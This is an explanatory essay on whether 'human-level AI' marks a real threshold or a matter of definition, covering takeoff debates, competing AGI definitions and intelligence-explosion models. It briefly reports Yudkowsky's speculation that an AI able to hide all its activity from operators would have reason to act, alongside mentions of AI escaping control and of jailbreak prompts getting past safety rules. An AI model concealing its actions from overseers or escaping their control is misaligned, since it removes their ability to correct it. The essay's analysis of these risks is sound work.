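# Is human-level AI a real threshold or a matter of definition? How to judge claims of a sharp transition

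## What is being claimed when people speak of a human-level threshold

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that performs as well as people do, but definitions vary in which tasks, people and conditions they use for the comparison. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a family of related definitions that vary in the same ways. They all describe broadly capable AI, and most also compare it with humans. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, gives a common definition in its briefing *AGI*, by which an AGI would match or exceed people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

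Many forecasts treat human-level AI as a line after which things change abruptly, with AI taking over AI research, replacing workers wholesale, or escaping human control. Critics reply that the line's position depends on a chosen definition, and that nothing in the world need change when AI crosses it. Scott Alexander's history of the argument, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), starts in 2008, when Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in front of thousands of blog readers. Hanson, an economist, expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, disagreed. The disputed period is now called "takeoff", meaning the passage of AI from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one.

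### Four claims in one phrase

People who say AI will cross a human-level threshold may mean any of the following, and they often switch from one meaning to another within a paragraph.

1. **Naming:** there is a level of performance that we agree to call human.
2. **Jump:** AI capability leaps at that level.
3. **Slope:** the rate of AI progress changes at that level.
4. **Effects:** what AI does to the world changes abruptly at that level.

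The naming claim can be pure convention. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It could have used the median adult instead. That would change the date on which AI "reaches human level", possibly by years, without changing any machine. The claims about jumps, slopes and effects are factual, and can be false however we define the term. The definitional objection, that where "human-level" begins is a choice about words, can therefore be entirely right about the naming claim without refuting the others. Equally, agreement on a definition would give no reason to expect anything to happen at that level.

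A toy example keeps the factual claims apart. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), Katja Grace's research group mentions boats that improve continuously until one of them can reach the next island. Put some invented numbers on that. The best boat of the first year has a range of 10 km, and each year's best boat adds 10 km, up to year four. Here are three ways the story might go on:

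| Range of the year's best boat (km) | Year 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Jump | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Change of slope | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |

Suppose the harbourmaster calls a boat "seagoing" once its range passes 45 km. Boats become seagoing in year five in every row, so nobody can tell from the crossing alone which row they are in.

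In the jump row, range grows by 50 km in a year when the past trend predicted 10. AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity, a one-time jump far above the past trend, by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier pace. This jump equals five years of progress. In AI Impacts' real example, computer chess records jumped by slightly more than five years' progress in 2007. After the jump, the old pace resumes. When the slope changes instead, range grows steadily by 20 km a year rather than 10, with no single jump. Both rows reach 120 km by year eight, so an observer who had only the figures for years four and eight could not tell whether a jump or a faster rate had produced the increase.

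Nothing sudden happens to the boats in the top row. But if there is an island 45 km offshore, nobody can reach it for four years, and in year five anyone with a new boat can. This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in an underlying quantity near a particular value produces a large change in outcome. If the island were 200 km offshore, there would be no such change in year five. The abruptness comes from the island's location, which is a feature of the sea rather than of the boats.

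The island also shows that each factual claim can be true without the others. If the only land is 200 km away, the sudden arrival of a 90 km boat lets nobody reach new land, so there is a jump without abrupt effects or a lasting change of slope. The doubled rate in the bottom row likewise has no abrupt effects for years. If there is land at 45 km, abrupt effects occur even though neither the level nor the rate of progress has changed suddenly.

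Nuclear fission is a real case of this last kind, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each neutron in a lump of uranium leads, on average, to some number of further neutrons, and adding a little more uranium moves that number smoothly from just below one to just above one. The reaction dies out below one and runs away above it, though the physics of each collision stays the same. Yudkowsky gave a more speculative case for AI in a written debate with Christiano in 2021. He thinks an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to wait, while one that can hide everything has reason to act. The two might be two hours of development apart.

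### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

Speed is progress per month or per year. A discontinuity is a departure from the earlier trend, which may already have been fast. If the range of boats had doubled every month since the first canoe, another doubling this month would be fast but continuous. If their range had grown by 100 metres a year for decades and then by 5 km in a single launch, that would be a discontinuity equal to fifty years of progress at the earlier, slow rate. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, makes the same distinction in its textbook, which says that even a fast takeoff can be continuous.

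The terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff add to the confusion because people define them differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later proposed a test based on world output. On his test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times today's rate. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* makes a fair complaint about the name. Christiano stressed that on the slow view AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems are already changing the world before the strongest ones exist. Yudkowsky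 called that framing disingenuous because people who hold the slow view usually also expect the large effects to come later, counting from today.

Whether progress counts as continuous also depends on what it is measured against. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning no large jumps in general capability so long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. This does not limit how fast capability can grow over time. They find it plausible that AI will automate research and so produce more and better AI, in a runaway feedback loop. If a laboratory got ten times the computing power in a month, its models might improve sharply that month without any discontinuity in this sense. AI Impacts also treat such a feedback loop as strictly continuous, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though people living through it may find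 it hard to distinguish from a jump.

The effects of AI can look abrupt even when AI itself grows at a constant rate. Christiano shows this with simple arithmetic in a comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. If AI substitutes perfectly for people, world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 while AI output triples every year, going from 1.2 to 3.7, 11, 33, 100 and 300. Total output then runs 101, 104, 111, 133, 200, 400, which is growth of 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%. AI's growth rate did not change when it drew level with people at 100, yet an economist who watched only the total could reasonably say that the world had changed in about the year AI passed humanity. By Christiano's test this is still just barely a slow takeoff, because output almost doubles in the four years before the final one-year doubling, and a little growth in human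 output would make up the difference. In practice people and AI working together produce more than the sum of the two, and Christiano expects that to make the takeoff considerably slower.

### Who holds what

Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" when asked whether AI will cross critical thresholds, chiefly because a human brain looks to them like a larger and slightly improved chimpanzee brain with vastly greater results. Their case for the danger of AI doesn't depend on this answer, only on the premise that AI keeps getting better, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses us. Yudkowsky also doesn't deny that progress is smooth at some level of description. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. But he denies that an almost-finished version has almost the same effect as the finished one. He therefore relies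 more on the claim about effects than on the claim about a jump, although he also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a system with few new ideas that broke the trend in playing strength. His position is hard to test because he expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, and an economic record with no break in trend fits that expectation as well as it fits the opposite one.

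Grace and Christiano think jumps are unlikely by default. AI Impacts judge the base rate of large discontinuities in technology to be extremely low and have seen no argument that convinces them to go higher for AGI, though they call it an open question. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, adds that many people who have thought about it disagree, so she is probably missing something. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with effects almost as large. His view is gradualist only by comparison with Yudkowsky's. He once gave a fast takeoff, by the output test, a 30% chance, and later raised that to 40–50%. He puts almost all of the probability close to the boundary between fast and slow, and under 10% on a truly sudden leap.

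The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the threshold that most people worry about. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden impacts. Firms, laws and habits take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology, and what a system can do (its capability) differs from what people allow it to do (its power). They consider the atomic bomb a milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and it changed the world at once, but they don't expect AGI to be unmistakable or to have immediate effects. They concede that if AI could improve itself without limit, some discontinuities in impact might follow, and they want early warning of such self-improvement.

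A large jump in capability next year would count heavily against Grace's view but much less against Narayanan and Kapoor's, so grouping them together as sceptics would be misleading. The camps also disagree less about the near term than the tone of the debate suggests. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecasters of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, but the two groups disagree about what comes after.

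### Why the answer matters

Much of present safety practice assumes that the next system will resemble the last. CeSIA gives the example of developers who learn of a prompt that gets a language model past its safety rules and fix the problem in the next version. This works only while the next version is still weak enough to fix. Shah and colleagues rely on the same assumption more deliberately. Because they expect approximate continuity, they can test their methods on current systems, correct mistakes as capabilities grow, and leave the most powerful systems for later. If a single step led from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely have missed some major problem. Very fast progress would also make the plan harder to carry out by leaving little calendar time to react, so they propose handing AI more of the safety work in that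 case.

The amount of warning differs in each case. A change of slope shows up in the rate of progress, if anyone is measuring it, and leaves some time to respond. A jump gives no notice in the trend, almost by definition. With a threshold effect, the graph of capability may be accurate but useless as a warning, because it doesn't show where the threshold is. AI Impacts notes that a single decisive deployment, or one party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, arguably requires a large discontinuity, so how much effort those dangers deserve depends on how likely one is. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it is too dangerous to wait until AI is slightly better than every human at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson for governments. They argue that where effects take decades to spread, a lead of a few months over a rival country matters little, and a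 crash programme to reach AGI first is a mistake.

Judging a particular forecast therefore takes several steps before looking at the AI data. The first is to specify whether the claim is about a jump, a change of slope or an abrupt effect, at what level, and how large. The second is to identify a mechanism that would cause it, as the island or the extra uranium did. The third is to choose a measure that neither creates a break nor hides one. The fourth is to check how often breaks of that size have happened in other technologies, and what the human case adds to that history. The AI data come last because someone who starts with the graphs can nearly always find one with a kink and another without, and so can support either conclusion.

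## Deciding whether the threshold is only a definition

We have to address the definitional objection before the other steps, because we can't check a forecast about a threshold we can't locate. The weak version of the objection is that people define human-level AI differently. That is true, but we could fix it by picking a definition. The stronger versions hold that no definition would mark a point of special importance.

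### Why the line looks arbitrary

An AI's skills reach human level at different times. Grace (2015) pointed out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that by the time an AI has all human skills, it will be far better than us at many of them, just as any "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic. Suppose people score 100 on each of five skills, and an AI's scores start at 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 and each rise by 10 points a year. The AI matches people on one skill in year one, on most of them in year five and on all of them in year nine, when its best score is 180. Its scores never resemble a person's. Someone who requires "most" skills will announce human-level AI four years before someone who requires all of them, though the AI improves at the same rate throughout.

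Real systems are uneven in this way, and people in the field often call them "jagged". OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). The two percentages aren't on the same scale, and without human scores on the same tests, they don't show exactly where Astra is better or worse than people. But a system that solves nearly all of the first set and fails most of the second is hard to place on a single scale of ability that has one point for human level.

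Grace also distinguished between a machine that can do what a person does at any cost and one that can do it for a person's wage, which people tend to imagine arriving together. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion to run today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. If a person would do the job for $15,000, a machine that could do it at any cost would arrive eight years before one that could do it for a person's wage, and most of the economic effects would presumably come with the later machine.

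The word "human" has problems of its own. According to Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, it names no fixed comparison class, because people differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way of adding up the results. Majumdar therefore treats generality as a relation. A system A is general only relative to a probability distribution μ over tasks τ, a performance measure Π and a budget of resources B, and its score is its average performance on tasks drawn from μ:

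G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

Suppose an AI scores 0.95 on programming and 0.40 on office administration, while a typical person scores 0.70 on both. The AI's average is just above the person's if 55% of the tasks are programming, and just below it if 54% are. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI with no stated tasks are "not false but undefined". The paper's further result, that no computable procedure can certify AGI, matters less in practice, because theorems of that type rule out a method that is right about every possible program. People can still test one system on a stated sample of tasks.

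Human performance also changes over time. Genewein and colleagues note that education, textbooks and better technology make people more capable, which raises the bar. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. They therefore fix the bar at roughly the median performance of today's individuals. Definitions based on work have a similar problem. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When machines take over a task, it gets cheaper, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. A system could therefore automate most of the work people were paid for in 2018 and still not meet the definition if it is judged against the work people do at the time of the test.

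Narayanan and Kapoor make the broadest version of the objection in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AGI matters because of its presumed effects, but that to recognise it we have to define it by properties of the system, which are only weakly linked to those effects. Definitions by impact, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world rather than a machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, which we shouldn't and won't do. Definitions by internal properties, such as whether a system really understands or plans as we do, are hard to apply because we can't easily observe those properties, and developers keep building systems that pass behavioural substitutes like the Turing test without having them. Definitions by behaviour come down to benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a system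 useful.

They therefore contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion nobody could mistake. They think "we'll know it when we see it" has already failed as a test for AGI. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some people saw a step change that deserved to be called AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. They guess that the two groups had different kinds of work in mind, which differ in how much it takes to turn general ability into a usable product. They conclude that we can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

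I̶t is a good argument against using AGI as an alarm bell, but it proves less about whether there is anything to detect.

The physical threshold behind an explosion is hard to see, unlike the explosion itself. Enrico Fermi's team knew that the Chicago pile had gone critical in 1942 only from their neutron counters, because it produced about half a watt.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, is less critical of the term AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Researchers settled on the name in 2002, at Shane Legg's suggestion, to distinguish their ambitions from chess programs and spam filters, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). AGI was then so far off that the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Toner argues that today's systems have passed some people's definitions and fall well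 short of others'. Serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

### What the objection leaves standing

A boundary can be vague and relative even though the difference between its two sides is real. No exact depth separates wading from swimming, and the depth that matters varies with the bather's height, but a non-swimmer who ignores the difference may drown. "Too deep" is undefined until we say for whom, and then it is a matter of fact. Similarly, under Majumdar's argument, people must state their tasks, measure and budget, and once they have, their claim is either true or false.

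This reply doesn't show that the transition is sharp, which is the main thing a believer in a threshold has to prove. If the boundary is a wide zone, we should expect change to be spread across it unless some mechanism concentrates the change in one place.

Toner's own advice is more useful to that believer. Anyone predicting a phase change should drop "AGI", name the specific milestone that will trigger it, and explain why. She offers several:

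- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion;
- AI as adaptable as people, which could lead to massive and permanent job loss;
- AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips, and could therefore do without us;
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral status, which should change how we treat it.

These are imprecise too. For example, saying that AI is as adaptable as people leaves open which people. But each has a stated consequence, and resolving an argument about one doesn't resolve the others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, saying we might have AGI while being far from AI that improves itself without limit, or the reverse.

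Definitions account for much of the disagreement, but not all of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, although a machine that does every task better should be able to do every job. Yet the review finds that even with the same definition, people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

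One of its examples doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence, because the experts disagreed about whether a specific event would happen. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's computer-checked solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

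### Taking the word away

David Chalmers's paper *Verbal Disputes* (2011) gives a general test for whether a dispute is verbal or substantive. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly substantive; if they can't, it was probably verbal. Chalmers uses an example from William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the far side, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the phrase "go round", they all agree that he passes to its north, east, south and west and that he never gets behind its back, so they have nothing left to disagree about.

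Some disputes over AGI are like the dispute about the squirrel. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). In February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by four academics at UC San Diego, said that it does. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) replied that human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. If the two sides couldn't use the terms "AGI", "human-level" and "general intelligence", it would be hard to find anything that one side says a language model can do and the other says it can't.

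Other critics of the *Nature* comment disagree with it about more than a definition. Those who call language models "stochastic parrots" hold that the models only recombine their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. That claim contains none of the barred words, and experiments can test it. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the goal itself. AGI Society reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, which is strong evidence against the claim that language models must fail on new problems.

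The dispute about sharp transitions also passes the test. Yudkowsky and Soares could stop saying "AGI" and still disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether some level of AI ability would leave people unable to stay in control.

The ban on the disputed word has to cover synonyms such as "real understanding", or people will use those in its place. Any disagreement that remains may be about values rather than facts, in which case more data won't settle it. Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, so people who agree on every test result may still differ over which abilities deserve the term.

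### One system, five verdicts

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed his audience to "the AGI era", and he later said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that OpenAI made no official declaration. Here is how Astra fares under five published definitions of AGI.

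| Definition | What a system must do | Evidence | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Show breadth and competence comparable to an individual person's | Earlier frontier models already met the conversational and expert tiers | AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | Not shown |
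| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Match the median person on most cognitive tasks | Genewein and colleagues call current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" | Not AGI |
| Psychometric parity | Match a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability | GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 57% | Open until someone runs the tests |
| François Chollet's skill learning | Learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the set-up | Near the ceiling of the test, whose makers say this doesn't prove AGI |

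The four academics who argue for "yes" begin with what general intelligence does not require, according to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California. It doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes, or mastery of every task, since no person has that. It also doesn't require a human-like brain or a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They then look at evidence in three tiers, much as we judge one another. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged the model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next tier is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. Frontier models meet both. The academics don't require the top tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, because few people reach it.

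This argument is persuasive against definitions that would exclude most people. It is weaker against the psychometric approach, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. Those tests found critical weaknesses in AI's long-term memory storage, and an adult who couldn't store new memories would seem to us badly impaired, even if they had won many medals. The academics can answer that such a person would still be intelligent. But at that point both sides know what the machine can and can't do, and they disagree only about definitions, as in the squirrel example.

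In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), George Musser reports an even easier standard from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived years ago. Ben Goertzel, who helped promote the term, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

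Aguilera Briones similarly tested the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim could pass only under a definition based on task performance, and only if one accepted the choice of tasks. One person did the scoring, and part of it is now out of date. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and the verdict on skill learning was then a clear "no". Astra's scores come from a newer version of the benchmark, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of the change in the verdict comes from better machines, which could not have changed it if the question were only one of definition.

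Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on what we count as "the system". It got 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check it. A claim that combines the best results of several systems may describe abilities that no single system has.

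### When money depended on the word

Some verbal disputes matter because people have attached consequences to the word. Microsoft began funding OpenAI in 2019, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that, for years, their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Fortune (2025) described reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. Microsoft would lose valuable rights on the day of a declaration, even if the technology had not changed.

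The charter's definition was too loose for a contract. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises a 2024 report by the news site The Information that the contract also required the systems to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. That condition made the clause much easier to test, but it tied AGI to financial returns, which don't measure intelligence. A brilliant system can lose money, and OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

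In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Under the new terms, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end when the panel verified AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came sooner.

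The panel's role lasted six months. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that its own licence, no longer exclusive, would run through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder reported that the clause was gone, and Willison reads the new wording the same way. 虎嗅网 reports that Brockman confirmed this at Astra's launch, saying that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept. The companies said they wanted flexibility and certainty, so the new deal doesn't show whether AGI is a coherent idea. But it removes the need for a panel to choose among definitions like the five in the table, because the payments now run to a fixed date.

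### A checklist for claims about human-level AI

A forecaster who can answer these questions has a claim that could turn out to be false.

1. Which system is it, and what tools and supporting software does it have?
2. Which tasks count, in what proportions, and did someone fix the list before testing?
3. Which people are the comparison: the median adult, a well-educated adult or an expert? In what year, and with what tools?
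4. What success rate, cost and amount of human help are allowed? 虎嗅网 puts the time Astra can work independently at 12 hours if a 50% success rate will do, and at 70 minutes if the requirement is 80%.
5. What result would count as failure? Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, for example, listed ten tasks and said in advance that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.
6. What is supposed to change at that level, by how much and how soon? Anthropic has put a number on one such change, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.
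7. What would have happened anyway if the earlier trend had continued?

The first five answers only fix a level. The last two turn it into a claimed threshold.

The forecast "once we have human-level AI, the economy will take off" could be made testable with a random sample of 1,000 remote jobs that freelancers completed in 2025. AI would count as human-level once a single system can do 80% of them to the client's satisfaction, without human help and for no more than the freelancer charged. The forecast would be that world output then grows by more than 10% in at least one of the next three years, compared with about 3% now. If a system passes and growth stays near 3%, the forecast was wrong, and redefining "human-level" afterwards doesn't change that. If growth exceeds 10% while the best system still fails half the jobs, something important happened, but below the level the forecaster named.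 Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to take decades to spread, could bet against this forecast without first agreeing on a definition of AGI.

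## Naming a mechanism that could make the threshold real

A forecast of a sharp transition needs a cause, as the boats needed an island at 45 km. People have proposed four main ones for AI: a chain reaction of ideas, AI that improves AI, a last missing part, and a jump to universal understanding. Each would produce different early signs, so a forecast that names one can be shown wrong well before the predicted transition.

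### A chain reaction of ideas

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. An idea from outside is like a neutron entering the pile. Turing thought that in most people an idea leads on average to less than one further idea, so the train of thought dies away. In a small proportion of people, whose minds he called supercritical, one idea may lead to a whole theory. Animals seemed to him "very definitely subcritical", and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

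Suppose each event sets off k others on average. One event then leads to k events in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. If k is below 1, the expected total, including the first event, is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the total from 2 to 2.5, while raising it by the same amount from 0.9 takes the total from 10 to infinity. Steady progress in k therefore has small effects for a long time, then an enormous effect as k approaches 1.

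Reactor operators can predict when a reactor will go critical. *Subcritical Multiplication*, from a US Department of Energy handbook, gives an example in which operators gradually withdraw a neutron-absorbing rod. The neutron counter reads 50 per second at the start, 120 after 8 inches and 500 after 12. Dividing the starting count by each reading gives 1, 0.42 and 0.10, and extending that curve to zero shows that the reactor will go critical at about 13 inches. Disturbances also take longer to settle as a reactor nears that point. By the formula in nuclear-power.com's *Subcritical Multiplication*, a disturbance shrinks to 1% of its original size in about 44 generations when the multiplication factor k is 0.9, but in about 458 when k is 0.99.

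We could look for the same signs in AI by counting how many useful results a research system produces from one human suggestion before it stalls. If three successive models averaged 3.3, 5 and 10 results, the reciprocals would be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another drop of 0.1 would make the next model critical, even though the results themselves would look like ordinary progress.

A reaction can cross the threshold and still grow slowly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the figures for the Chicago pile, where k reached 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. With the same k but no late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth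 of a second. So k determines whether the reaction grows, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each generation of neutrons takes.

The best objection is that nobody has shown that a mind or an AI system has a stable k. One uranium atom is as easy to split as the next, but people tend to find the easy ideas first. A system might start with a k of 1.2 and fall to 0.9 once it had used up the easy ideas. Turing described his remarks as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments, and Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy. He uses the pile to set out the possibilities: AI self-improvement might fizzle out (k below 1), grow much as the world economy does (k just above 1), or explode (k far above 1). To choose between these, we need a real process whose returns we can estimate.

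### AI that improves AI

AI research is the obvious candidate for such a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every person at such work could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a time T, and each later doubling takes a fraction f of the time of the one before. The total time is T + fT + f²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − f) if f is below 1. With T at 12 months and f at 0.8, infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months. If f is 1 or more, there is no such limit:

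| Time needed for | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.8 | 40 months | 54 months | 59 months |
| f = 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| f = 1.25 | 8 years | 33 years | 343 years |

A modest difference in f separates an explosion from a slowdown, so it matters a lot what sets it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, model a world in which AI does all AI research. They assume that doubling the quality of the software doubles the effective number of AI researchers. More researchers speed up progress, by an amount that depends on a number λ, while ideas get harder to find, at a rate that depends on a number β. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the speed by 2^λ for the first reason and divides it by 2^β for the second, so:

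f = 2^(β − λ)

They average estimates from three fields of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The extra researchers then make progress 2.64 times as fast, but harder ideas slow it by a factor of 2.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

The λ looks high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although Chan and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio λ/β, which they call r. If r stayed the same but λ were 1, f would be about 0.82, which would still give an explosion, but a slower one. There is no explosion if r is below 1, and the 90% range for r includes such values in two of the three fields.

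As AI Impacts noted, even a successful loop produces acceleration rather than a jump, because each step is only a little quicker than the last. In the example with f at 0.8, yearly measurements would show one doubling in the first year, about 1.3 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 3.1 in the fourth. A run of shrinking doubling times is therefore the sign to look for beforehand, provided the shrinking doesn't come from extra chips or staff, since a company can speed up progress for a while by adding more of both.

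The infinity at month 60 is an artifact of the formula. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time to go round the loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that. In the example, the eighth doubling takes 2.5 months, while large training runs can now take three months or more. Improving a model after its main training run is quicker, but it is unclear how far developers can get that way.

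#### When AI can do only part of the research

Many models of the loop treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

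An explosion requires both the range of research tasks AI can do and its efficiency at them to improve fast enough. If AI could do half of all research tasks in unlimited quantity, Tadepalli's formula implies that total output would rise about sixfold and then stop rising, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI learned to do more tasks but no more efficiently, the same computers would be spread across more work. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the main uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. A return on efficiency below 1 prevents an explosion, and the central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

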